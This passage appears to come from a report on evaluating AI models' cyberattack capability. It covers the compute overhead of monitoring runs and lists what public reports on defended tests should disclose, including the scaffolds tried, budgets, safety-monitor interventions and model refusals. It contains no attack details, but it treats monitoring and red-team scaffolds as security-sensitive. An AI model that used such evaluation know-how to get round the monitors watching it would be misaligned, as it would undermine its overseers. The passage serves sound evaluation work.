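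The extra computing power needed for monitoring seems manageable. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. At that rate, the computing power for 12 unmonitored runs would be enough for 10 monitored ones. If all the runs failed, the upper bound would rise from 22% to 26%.

### What a report on a defended test should disclose

Some details of a scaffold could help attackers. The EU code lets developers publish summaries that leave out security-sensitive material, while giving regulators fuller documentation. Evaluators could likewise describe the scaffold's functions in public and keep its prompts and settings for regulators. A public report should still include:

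- **The claim:** the attacker's skill and budget, the objective, the number of attempts, and whether the claim concerns one organisation or any of several.
- **The results:** runs and successes with and without the defender, the 95% upper bound for each, and the number of unfinished runs with the reason each one ended.
- **The scaffolds:** every scaffold tried, including the unsuccessful ones, how each handled memory, replanning and tool errors, and whether anyone tuned it on the same range or defender.
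- **The budgets:** limits on tokens, time and turns, and whether success was still rising at the largest budget.
- **The defender:** its model or staff, access, preparation time and budget, whether it learned between attempts, and whether the network's services kept working.
- **Interference:** setup faults, leaked information, messages from operators and actions by the safety monitor.
- **Restrictions:** limits on internet access, tools or targets that a real attacker wouldn't face, and any refusals by the model.
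- **The margins:** separate allowances for better scaffolds and later improvements, with the evidence for each.
- **The expiry date:** when the assessment lapses, and which new scaffolds, price changes or model updates would trigger an earlier retest.
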